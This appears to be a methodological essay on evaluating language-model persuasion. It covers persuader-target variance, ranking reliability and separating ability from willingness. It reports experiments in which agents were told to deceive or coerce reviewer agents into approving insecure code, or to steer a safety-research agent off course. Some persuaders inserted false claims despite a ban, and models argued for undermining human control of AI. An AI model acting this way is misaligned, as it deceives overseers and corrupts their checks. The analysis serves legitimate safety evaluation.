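If persuading and resisting persuasion depended on the same general social skill, good persuaders would also be good at resisting, and testing a model in one role would tell us much about how it performs in the other. Four tests have measured this relationship. A positive correlation in the table means that better persuaders are also better at resisting persuasion.

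| Test | Models | Outcome | Persuading and resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakhawat and Sadab | 8 | Share of $100 given | 0.33 (rank correlation) |
| Sadab and colleagues | 15 | Games won in each role | 0.14 |
| Mazur's benchmark | 15 | Belief shift | About 0.31 |
| *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* | 9 | Size of any belief change | Reported as negative |

None of the first three figures is clearly different from zero. With only eight models, the approximate 95% interval for AREG's 0.33 runs from −0.5 to 0.8. That range is compatible with both no relationship and a close one, so it doesn't establish Sakhawat and Sadab's conclusion that the two abilities are independent.

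AREG's result also depends heavily on two models, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen3 Next, which take the bottom two places in both persuasion and resistance. Across all eight models, the ordinary correlation between persuasion and resistance ratings is 0.63, almost twice the rank correlation. Without those two, the ordinary correlation falls to −0.39 and the rank correlation to −0.54. Among the other six, the better persuaders were, if anything, easier to persuade.

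So the choice of models may partly explain why *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a master's thesis, reports the opposite relationship. It tested nine open models with 1.8 to 14 billion parameters, while most models in the money games were much larger. Each model played 18 characters, who argued about propaganda statements taken from posts on the war in Ukraine.

The thesis also measures persuasion differently. It estimates the target's beliefs before and after a single argument from the probabilities the target assigns to possible answers. It then calculates the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between the two, which is zero if nothing changed and grows with the size of the change. This measure ignores direction, so a shift from 30% belief to 70% scores 0.08, the same as a shift from 70% to 30%. An argument that backfires therefore scores as high as one that works, and a target whose answers change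 easily for any reason looks persuadable. An earlier benchmark that the thesis describes avoided this by giving each change a plus or minus sign.

The persuader could also choose whether to support or oppose each statement. A model whose characters often disagree with the target has more room to change the target's mind than one whose characters usually agree with it, so part of a high persuader score may reflect unusual opinions.

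Another possible explanation is that responding strongly to the prompt helps a target resist in one kind of test and makes it easier to persuade in the other. A model that follows its prompt closely will keep its money when told to, and may also be good at raising money when told to, which would produce a positive correlation between persuading and resisting. In the belief test, the target had no instruction to resist, so a model that responds strongly to whatever is in its prompt might both write vivid arguments and accept them. Researchers could test this by running the same models in both kinds of test. They could also recalculate the thesis's scores, keeping the sign of each change, to see how much of the reported relationship comes from changes in the wrong direction.

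### Tests in which the persuader matters more

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that persuaders matter more than the money game might suggest. It uses five more realistic settings. In three of them, one agent needs a reviewer agent to approve something the reviewer should reject: a proposal that conflicts with a data-protection policy, code with a security flaw, or a report that departs from its research plan. In the fourth, two agents schedule a meeting for their users. In the fifth, two agents do AI safety research together, and one tries to steer the other in an unproductive direction.

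The researchers instructed the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion in separate runs, but tested only persuasion in the research setting. The targets in the review and scheduling settings were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini. The research setting used a different set of models, also with three targets. In the control runs, the same pairs of agents did the same task without an instruction to exert undue influence. Across the three review settings, the instruction to persuade raised the approval rate by 19 percentage points, the instruction to deceive by 31 and the instruction to coerce by 6.

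Repeated decisions in the influence runs may inflate these figures. A control run ends at the reviewer's first decision, while an influence run continues after a rejection, so the reviewer may decide up to four times. Suppose a reviewer approves 5% of requests at random at each decision. Without any persuasion, the control would show 5% approval and the influence runs would show 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. An inconsistent reviewer would look more susceptible than a consistent one for this reason alone. A control in which the agent simply resubmits its request would remove the problem.

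In the research setting, results depended strongly on the persuader. On average, the instruction to persuade raised the rate at which targets adopted the new direction by 21 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast produced large increases against at least two of the three targets, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini had little or no detectable effect. The largest increase, over 62 points, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 against itself, so it may partly reflect that model's susceptibility as a target.

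In the scheduling setting, whether persuasion helped or harmed the persuader depended on the target. The persuader scored 1 for its preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a bad time or no meeting. The instruction to persuade raised the share of runs that ended with the preferred time from 3% to 36%, but another 35% ended with no meeting. Most of these failures involved Claude Sonnet 4.6, which often offered a compromise that the persuader rejected. Persuasion lowered the persuader's score in five of the six pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target and raised it in seven of the twelve pairs with the other two targets. An evaluator who used only Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target would probably have concluded that persuasion backfires.

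Susceptibility also varied with the form of influence. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they named the threat 80% of the time and usually said it did not affect their decision. They were much worse at detecting lies. A target's resistance to threats is therefore weak evidence of its resistance to deception. The label "persuasion" is also imprecise, since 57% of the persuasion runs in the review settings contained a false claim even though the prompt forbade fabrication.

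Smith and colleagues don't divide the variance between persuaders and targets, so their results can't be compared directly with the 47% and 2% from the money game. But they do show that the small persuader share in that game isn't a general rule. An agent that can cite documents, use tools or work beside its target for many turns has more ways to persuade than one that can only ask for a donation.

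### Pairs that show no effect at all

The three review settings contain 54 combinations of persuader, target and setting. In four of them, the target approved nothing in either the control runs or the persuasion runs. Coercion had seven such combinations, and deception had one.

The estimated effect in these cases is exactly zero, but that doesn't prove that the persuader had no influence. If a target approves none of 100 requests, its true approval rate could still be as high as about 3%. The persuader may also have brought the target close to approval many times, which a yes-or-no outcome doesn't record. Results from other pairs can help explain the zero. If the same persuader succeeds with other targets on the same task, this target is probably strict. If every persuader fails with every target, the task is probably too hard to show differences between them.

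Evaluators should keep persuader-target pairs in their averages even when the target didn't move and the pair allows no statistical test. If a persuader raises approval by 30 points with one target, 20 with another and 0 with a third, its average is about 17 points. Dropping the third target would raise the average to 25, so the persuader's failure with that target would improve its score.

For persuasion, 29 of the 50 combinations that could be tested showed a statistically significant increase in approval, and one showed a significant decrease. The other 20 may still include real effects, because the test of a single combination had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least 13 to 25 points. The tests would have missed many effects of 10 points. Listing which pairs "work" will therefore make targets look more different than they are.

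### When the ranking depends on the targets

A persuader can lead a ranking because it does especially well against a few targets. In AREG, DeepSeek V3.2 raised the most money, 28% on average. Sakhawat and Sadab describe it as the most successful persuader against every other model, but in their pairwise results it ranks first against only three of its seven targets. It took 65% from Mixtral and 56% from Qwen3 Next, but an average of only 16% from the other five.

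DeepSeek's lead clearly depended on the two weakest targets. If those two models are left out and the averages are corrected for missing self-pairs, Llama 3.3 70B leads the remaining six persuaders and DeepSeek is about average. The new order isn't reliable either, since each pair played only five games and the difference between DeepSeek and Llama is no larger than its standard error.

Even a change of settings within one target can alter the order. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) tested four persuaders on Qwen2.5-7B and on Hunyuan, a model from Tencent that can run with or without an explicit reasoning step. Higher scores mean more movement toward the persuader's side:

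| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B | Hunyuan with reasoning | Hunyuan without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Hunyuan with reasoning | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Hunyuan without reasoning | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

When Qwen2.5-7B is the target, the four persuaders are almost tied. When the target is Hunyuan with reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 beats Qwen2.5-7B as a persuader by 0.26, but it loses to Qwen2.5-7B by 0.08 when the target is Hunyuan without reasoning. A test with only one of these targets would have been misleading about the difference between the two persuaders.

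### How many targets a ranking needs

*Reliability* is the share of the variance in persuaders' measured scores that comes from real differences in their average strength. It is also the correlation to expect between the scores from two separate panels of the same size. If every persuader meets the same *t* targets and has *m* conversations with each, the formula is:

**reliability = V_persuader / (V_persuader + V_pairing / t + V_noise / (t × m))**

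The three variances are those of the persuader effects, the pairing effects and single conversations. Adding targets reduces both the pairing term and the noise from single conversations, while adding conversations per target reduces only the noise. The variance between targets doesn't appear because an easily persuaded target raises every persuader's score equally.

Suppose the variances are 0.16 for persuaders, 0.16 for pairings and 0.64 for noise, and each pair has 30 conversations. The last column shows how often the test would rank two randomly chosen persuaders correctly, assuming normal distributions.

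| Targets | Reliability | Reliability with unlimited conversations | Right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 82% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 86% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 93% |

With one target, reliability can't exceed 0.50 however many conversations the evaluator runs, because the pairing effects are as large as the differences between persuaders. Spreading the same number of conversations over more targets works better. With 150 conversations per persuader, reliability is 0.49 with one target, 0.82 with five and 0.94 with thirty.

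The number of targets needed for a chosen reliability *R* follows from rearranging the formula:

**targets = [R / (1 − R)] × (V_pairing + V_noise / m) / V_persuader**

In the example, a reliability of 0.8 requires 4 × (0.16 + 0.021) / 0.16, or about 4.5 targets, so the evaluator needs five. Halving the variance between persuaders would double the number required. A panel large enough to separate a strong model from a weak one may therefore be too small to rank several models of similar strength.

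In the tournament by Sadab and colleagues, each requester met 14 holders about five times each, which gives a reliability of about 0.69 based on the tournament's variances. With a single holder, reliability could never exceed 0.40. The 0.69 is uncertain because the 95% interval for the requester share runs from 1.8% to 8.5%, and those limits would give reliabilities of about 0.67 and 0.90.

Measuring susceptibility took far less effort in that game. Swapping the two roles in the formula gives a reliability of 0.98 for the holders' scores. With only three requesters and five games per pair, the reliability would have been about 0.92. A developer who only wants to know how easily its model gives way may therefore need just a few persuaders, as long as some of them are strong.

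These calculations hold only if every persuader meets the same targets. If each persuader in the money game met its own five randomly chosen holders and the evaluator compared simple averages, the variance between holders would also enter the formula. With five games per pair, reliability would fall from 0.45 to 0.15. A regression can recover some of the lost reliability if the persuaders share enough targets.

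The formula also treats targets as unrelated. Models from one developer, or several characters played by one model, may respond similarly to the same persuaders. If the pairing effects of any two targets have a correlation of 0.5, five targets in the example give a reliability of only 0.61, slightly less than two unrelated targets would. Smith and colleagues chose their targets partly because they engaged with the scenarios and followed their prompts, so less predictable models might respond differently. Topics add a similar error, which more targets don't reduce.

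The number of targets matters only when a claim extends to models that the evaluator did not test.

### Whether a trained persuader also moves new targets

Pairing effects matter especially when developers train a persuader by rewarding it for moving a target. The persuader may improve partly by gaining general skill and partly by learning that target's weaknesses. If it gains 20 points with the target it trained on, and 3, 4 and 5 points with three others, its general improvement is about 4 points. Testing only on the training target would give an estimate five times too high.

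The requester that Sadab and colleagues trained gives some evidence that persuasive skill can carry over to new targets. It learned from games in which two DeepSeek models had raised money from the tournament's holders. The researchers then tested it against two small models that had not taken part, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini. It took 68% of their money, compared with 44% for the untrained version, a gain of 24 points (95% interval 9 to 40). An earlier, smaller run, with a different model in place of Phi-3.5-mini, had shown a gain of 15 points that could have been chance.

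This transfer may be limited to easy targets. The same requester took only 2% from the trained holder, so it had not learned to overcome firm resistance. It also learned by imitating examples from games with many different holders. A persuader that practises against one target for thousands of conversations could become much more specialised.

To detect such specialisation, an evaluator needs to test the persuader on targets that played no part in its training, including some that are hard to persuade, and report the gain with them separately from the gain with the training target. Developers can train against any target whose identity is public, so a benchmark that always uses the same well-known models should also include a few undisclosed ones.

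## Separating a persuader's ability from its willingness

A varied panel of targets makes a persuader effect less dependent on any one target, but the effect can still mix how well a model persuades when it tries with how often it tries. Some models refuse to argue for a false claim or to trick someone out of money. If the evaluator records each refusal as a shift of zero, a skilled persuader that often refuses can get the same score as a less skilled one that always complies.

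Refusals also distort the rest of a crossed table. Suppose persuaders A and B are equally skilled, and either would move target X by 40 points and target Y by 10. A argues every time, but B refuses half of its assignments:

| Belief shift | Target X | Target Y |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader A | 40 | 10 |
| Persuader B | 20 | 5 |

Persuader A moves target X 20 points more than the other persuader does, and target Y 5 points more. The row and column averages predict that A will move X by 36.25 points. A actually moves X by 40, so the table shows a pairing effect of +3.75, even though neither persuader has a special advantage with either target.

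Targets can also get credit for a persuader's refusals. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* defines a listener's resistance as one minus the persuader's success rate, so a persuader's refusal to argue counts as resistance by the listener. The researchers attribute Llama-3.1-8B's weak results as a persuader to its conservative safety mechanisms, but a success rate alone can't show how much of the weakness comes from refusals.

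### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

The most direct evidence on this problem comes from Dementaviciute and colleagues, who ran nine published methods on the same fifteen models to see whether the methods identify the same models as the best persuaders. GPT-4.1-mini was the target in every method, replacing self-play in three of them, and GPT-4o was the judge wherever a method needed one. Neither was among the fifteen persuaders, which ranged from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. The researchers excluded tournaments because a model's result in a tournament depends on which other models take part.

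| Method | What the persuader does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce Meat | Encourages a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in stated intention |
| Subjective Opinion | Argues for a social or political claim | Change in stated support |
| Rationale | Justifies choosing one argument over another | Wins against a GPT-4 text |
| Benign Request | Talks a reluctant target into something harmless | Judge's rating |
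| Rewrite Text | Makes a human-written text more persuasive | Rating by a trained scorer |
| False Claim | Writes misleading evidence for a wrong answer | Share of targets' answers that repeat it |
| MakeMePay | Plays a con artist | Dollars obtained |
| MakeMeSay | Gets the target to say a codeword unknowingly | Share of games won |
| Mislead Debate | Defends a wrong answer in a group | Shift in the group's answers |

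The first five tasks involve *rational persuasion*, because the persuader can reach the goal without deceiving anyone. The last four require manipulation.

Seven models came first in at least one method. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in two and last in another. Mislead Debate gave less repeatable rankings than the other methods, partly because of a tight limit on message length, so the main analysis uses only the other eight. Their rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The closest pair reached 0.73.

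Noise explains little of this disagreement. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two methods' reliabilities estimates what it would be if both sets of scores were perfectly precise, and this correction raised the average correlation only to 0.29. The choice of models adds more uncertainty, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.50, but even 0.50 is well below the 0.7 that researchers often expect from two measures of the same thing.

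The limited agreement between methods came mostly from the weaker models, which nearly all methods placed near the bottom. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten models the researchers ran on their own machines, and 0.00 among the five models, including the most capable ones, that they reached through developers' servers. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but safety rules mainly concern these models.

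The type of task seems to matter too. The five rational persuasion methods had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another, while the three reliable manipulation methods averaged only 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the rational ones. The researchers grouped the methods in eighteen ways, and this difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of groupings. But an earlier study they cite, which tested six models in six manipulation settings, also found that the models' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.055 between settings.

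### Models that declined to argue

Persuasion research has no common rule for scoring refusals. Of the seven academic studies behind these methods, five don't mention refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues gave refused and empty attempts a score of zero, then recalculated the rankings without those attempts. Excluding them raised the average correlation between the eight methods from 0.25 to 0.34.

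More than half of this rise came from leaving out Claude Fable 5.1's result in MakeMeSay, where it refused every game. Nearly all of the rest came from MakeMePay, where Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B refused almost every time. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two in four of the five rational persuasion methods but in the bottom two in all three reliable manipulation methods. Its low manipulation scores show that it seldom manipulated on request, not that it was bad at manipulation.

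Counting open refusals still misses models that decline without saying so. In False Claim, each persuader was asked to write paragraphs of misleading evidence for each of 120 wrong answers, one in each of eleven styles, or 1,320 paragraphs in all. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the wrong answer instead of supporting it. The share of paragraphs with either kind of refusal ranged from 12% for LG's EXAONE-4.0.1-32B to 84% for Claude Fable 5.1.

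These differences largely determined the ranking. Models that declined more often scored lower, with a correlation of −0.81. Among paragraphs that supported the wrong answer, 91% of GPT-5.6 Sol's succeeded, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Counting only these paragraphs raised False Claim's average correlation with the other reliable methods from −0.26 to 0.38.

A strong persuader can score low if it often doesn't argue for the wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol argued for the wrong answer in about 36% of its paragraphs and succeeded in 91% of those, for a score of about 33% across all its assignments. A model that argued for the wrong answer as often as EXAONE (88% of paragraphs) and succeeded at the median rate would score about 55%.

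### The problem with counting only the attempts

Leaving out the cases a persuader declines can distort estimates of its ability, because models may not decline at random. Suppose persuaders A and B are equally skilled, and both succeed with 90% of obscure false claims and 30% of well-known ones. A argues for 50 of each and succeeds 60% of the time. B argues for all 50 obscure claims but only 10 of the well-known ones, so it succeeds in 48 of 60 attempts, or 80%. B appears 20 points better because it skipped most of the well-known claims.

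GPT-5.6 Sol's 91% could contain the same bias. An evaluator could check this by comparing how other persuaders did on the claims GPT-5.6 Sol argued for and on those it corrected. If they also did much better on the first group, part of GPT-5.6 Sol's lead comes from which claims it argued for.

The simplest correction is to compare persuaders only on claims that both argued for. In the example, A also succeeds with 80% of the 60 claims that B agreed to argue for, so the false lead disappears. But with many models, few shared cases may remain. When Dementaviciute and colleagues removed refused, empty and unreadable attempts, no MakeMePay conversation had scores for all fifteen models. In Mislead Debate, the number of shared questions fell from 185 to 77, and the reliability of the scores fell from 0.74 to 0.39.

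A regression with a term for each claim makes better use of the data, but it still can't correct for a model that declines whenever it fails to think of a good argument. The model might argue well in one run and decline in another run on the same claim, and only the run where it argued would count.

An evaluator who doesn't want to make assumptions about the declined cases can report the full range of possible success rates. With full cooperation, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate would be 33% if it failed in every case it had declined and 97% if it succeeded in all of them. The width of this range equals the share of declined cases, so EXAONE's would span only 12 points. A wide range suggests that the test has measured ability poorly.

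Developers can avoid much of the problem by testing a model before its final safety training, as OpenAI does with MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. Such a model refuses less, though the later training may also change how well it argues. Outside researchers usually have access only to the released model. They can choose tasks that few models refuse, as Dementaviciute and colleagues did when they limited Benign Request to ethically neutral scenarios. But the results may be weak evidence about manipulation.

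### How much the fixed target mattered

Because GPT-4.1-mini was the target throughout, the rankings could have been specific to that model. The researchers therefore repeated two methods on twenty items each with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target. The new rankings correlated with the originals at 0.77 for Subjective Opinion and 0.83 for Benign Request. Running part of each test twice with GPT-4.1-mini had given correlations of 0.85 and 0.72, so changing the target changed the rankings about as much as running the test again.

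This result is reassuring for comparisons between persuaders as different as these fifteen, but less so for comparisons between models of similar strength. Neither repeated method was a manipulation task, so the check doesn't show whether the con artists in MakeMePay would rank the same way against a second target.

The result for Reduce Meat was much less reassuring. GPT-4.1-mini played two characters, one easy to persuade and one hard, and the persuader rankings from the two had a correlation of −0.30. With fifteen models, that is only about one standard error below zero, so it doesn't prove that the order reverses, but it also provides no evidence that persuaders who do well with one character do well with the other.

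The combined score for the two characters nonetheless had a reliability of 0.82. Researchers estimate reliability by splitting the conversations into random halves and comparing them. Both characters appear in each half, so differences between their rankings don't lower the estimate. A combined score can therefore be reliable even when the ranking depends on the target, so evaluators who use several characters should also compare the rankings for each character.

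The target's instructions also mattered. In Benign Request, GPT-4.1-mini accepted almost every request until the researchers told it to resist, as the original study's code does. Without that instruction, a severe ceiling effect would have made it hard to tell persuaders apart. The choice of judge mattered less in two of the three methods that used one. A second judge almost exactly reproduced the rankings for Rationale and MakeMeSay (0.97 or higher), but not for Benign Request (0.73).

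### When a persuasion score follows general capability

A more capable model may persuade better because it knows more facts, follows its instructions more closely or stays on topic. To see how much of each ranking capability might explain, Dementaviciute and colleagues gave all fifteen models two ordinary tests, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of instruction following, and averaged the results into a capability score.

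| Method | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with the other methods' average ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Rationale | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Reduce Meat | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Rewrite Text | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| MakeMeSay | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Benign Request | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| MakeMePay | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| False Claim | −0.57 | −0.37 |

With fifteen models, correlations between −0.52 and 0.52 often arise by chance, so those for Benign Request and MakeMePay are not clearly different from zero. The negative correlation for False Claim is largely due to willingness, since the more capable models declined more often (a correlation of 0.76).

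Two methods can agree simply because both favour capable models. A *partial correlation* estimates what agreement remains after removing the part that capability predicts. If *r* is the correlation between two methods, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with capability, it is:

**(r − a × b) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))**

Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat have a correlation of 0.56. Their correlations with capability, 0.90 and 0.63, would alone produce a correlation of about 0.57, so nothing is left once capability is removed. For False Claim and Reduce Meat, removing capability raises the correlation from −0.11 to 0.39, because the models' tendency to decline had hidden some agreement. Averaged over all pairs of the eight methods, the correlation falls from 0.25 to 0.15.

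Subjective Opinion may still measure persuasion, since general capability may bring skill at argument. But the score can't show that a model is more persuasive than its other test results would predict. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a large study of human participants in which most of the advantage of larger models disappeared once the researchers accounted for basics such as staying on topic.

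The name evaluators give such a score also matters. "Persuasiveness" suggests a quality that carries over from one task to the next, which these rankings do little to support. A label such as "shift in GPT-4.1-mini's support for subjective claims" is clumsy, but the data can support it. Evaluators who want to make a broader claim need several tasks that match the risk in question, and should report how closely each score correlates with general capability.

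### Measuring attempts directly

Evaluators can also measure willingness without checking whether the target changes its mind. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) to do this in *It's the Thought that Counts*. They define an attempt as any content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. They reason that a message that fails with one simulated listener may still work on a vulnerable person, or on a few people among millions.

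APE has 600 topics, from harmless opinions about cake to conspiracy theories and incitement to violence. GPT-4o plays a user who starts out opposed to a statement, and the model under test has instructions to change the user's mind. A separate copy of GPT-4o then labels each of its messages as an attempt or not, while a smaller model looks for refusals. Inspect Evals' *APE*, a public version of the test, turns these labels into three shares for the first message:

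- **attempt rate:** messages labelled as attempts, with no refusal
- **refusal rate:** messages with an explicit refusal
- **non-persuasive rate:** everything else

The three shares add up to 100%. The last share would include a model that corrects a claim without refusing, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in False Claim. The public version also has a baseline condition with instructions for a neutral discussion, which can show whether a model starts persuading without being asked.

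Three researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand, excluding plain refusals because they were too easy to label. Their majority verdict matched GPT-4o's label 84% of the time. Across five labelling models, GPT-4o's measured attempt rate on the most harmful topics ranged from 56% to 65%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user, GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 28% to 19%. Chance could explain this drop, but willingness may also depend on the target, which evaluators can check with a crossed design.

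Developers can change a model's willingness a great deal from one version to the next, so an attempt rate needs an exact model version and date, and the results for particular models are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2025 tests, GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of the 100 most harmful topics, although it refused every request for direct help with the same acts. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted it on about 30%, while o3 and o4-mini nearly always refused. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reported that a later version of Gemini 2.5 was over 50 percentage points less willing than earlier ones. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reported that by February 2026, newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied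 with almost any request.

A model's willingness to persuade depends on the topic, so an attempt rate should be reported with the topic it was measured on. When Inspect Evals retested three of the 2025 models in March 2026, GPT-4.1 attempted persuasion on 10% of the most harmful topics but on 98% of those about undermining human control of AI. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 3% and 93%.

Safety training can also hide ability that retraining could recover. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, and its attempt rates on five kinds of harmful topic rose from 48–91% to 93–100%. If a model scores low only because it refuses, the low score therefore gives little assurance against misuse by people who can retrain it.

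But a high rate of attempts doesn't guarantee a large effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. In one condition, the model had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. In another, it had the same goal but was told not to deceive. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's messages in the first condition contained manipulation, such as appeals to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% in the second. Yet people's beliefs and actions did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, though this may reflect which conversations prompted them.

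The model argued for its goal in both conditions, so this experiment compares two ways of persuading. It shows why evaluators can't infer the effect of manipulation from how much of it appears in a transcript.

### Three figures for each persuader

Evaluators can keep ability and willingness apart by reporting three numbers: the attempt rate, the average shift when the model made an attempt, and the average shift over all assigned cases. This invented example counts a declined case as zero:

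| Persuader | Attempt rate | Shift given an attempt | Shift over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 12 | 12 |
| B | 30% | 40 | 12 |
| C | 30% | 12 | 3.6 |

A and B have the same overall score, but B would be far more dangerous if someone removed its safeguards. B and C attempt the tasks equally often and differ only in skill. The overall shift predicts what the released model does when a user gives it these tasks. The shift given an attempt matters more if someone steals or retrains the model, and the attempt rate shows how well the model's safeguards work.

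The general formula for the last column is:

**attempt rate × shift given an attempt + (1 − attempt rate) × shift otherwise**

The last term is not always zero. If B's corrections move targets 5 points away from the assigned claim, its overall shift is 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 5, or 8.5 points. Evaluators should therefore record how the target responds to a correction and assign zero only when a refusal ends the conversation. Labelers should see the persuader's message but not the target's answer, because knowing that an argument worked could make them more likely to count it as an attempt.

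Evaluators who report the shift given an attempt also need to list the claims the model attempted, so that readers can see whether it skipped the hard ones. In a crossed table, they can fit one regression to whether the persuader made an attempt and another to how far the target shifted when it did, using the same terms for persuader, target and topic.

These figures still count a half-hearted argument as a full attempt, and a finer scale of effort may not fix this. When Kowal and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue with varying intensity, the labeller identified the level correctly 86% of the time with two levels, but only 58% with three and 2% with a hundred. An evaluator who suspects that a model is holding back can compare the shifts it produces on harmful and harmless claims that are equally hard for other persuaders. If the model does worse than the others only on the harmful claims, reluctance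 is a likely explanation.
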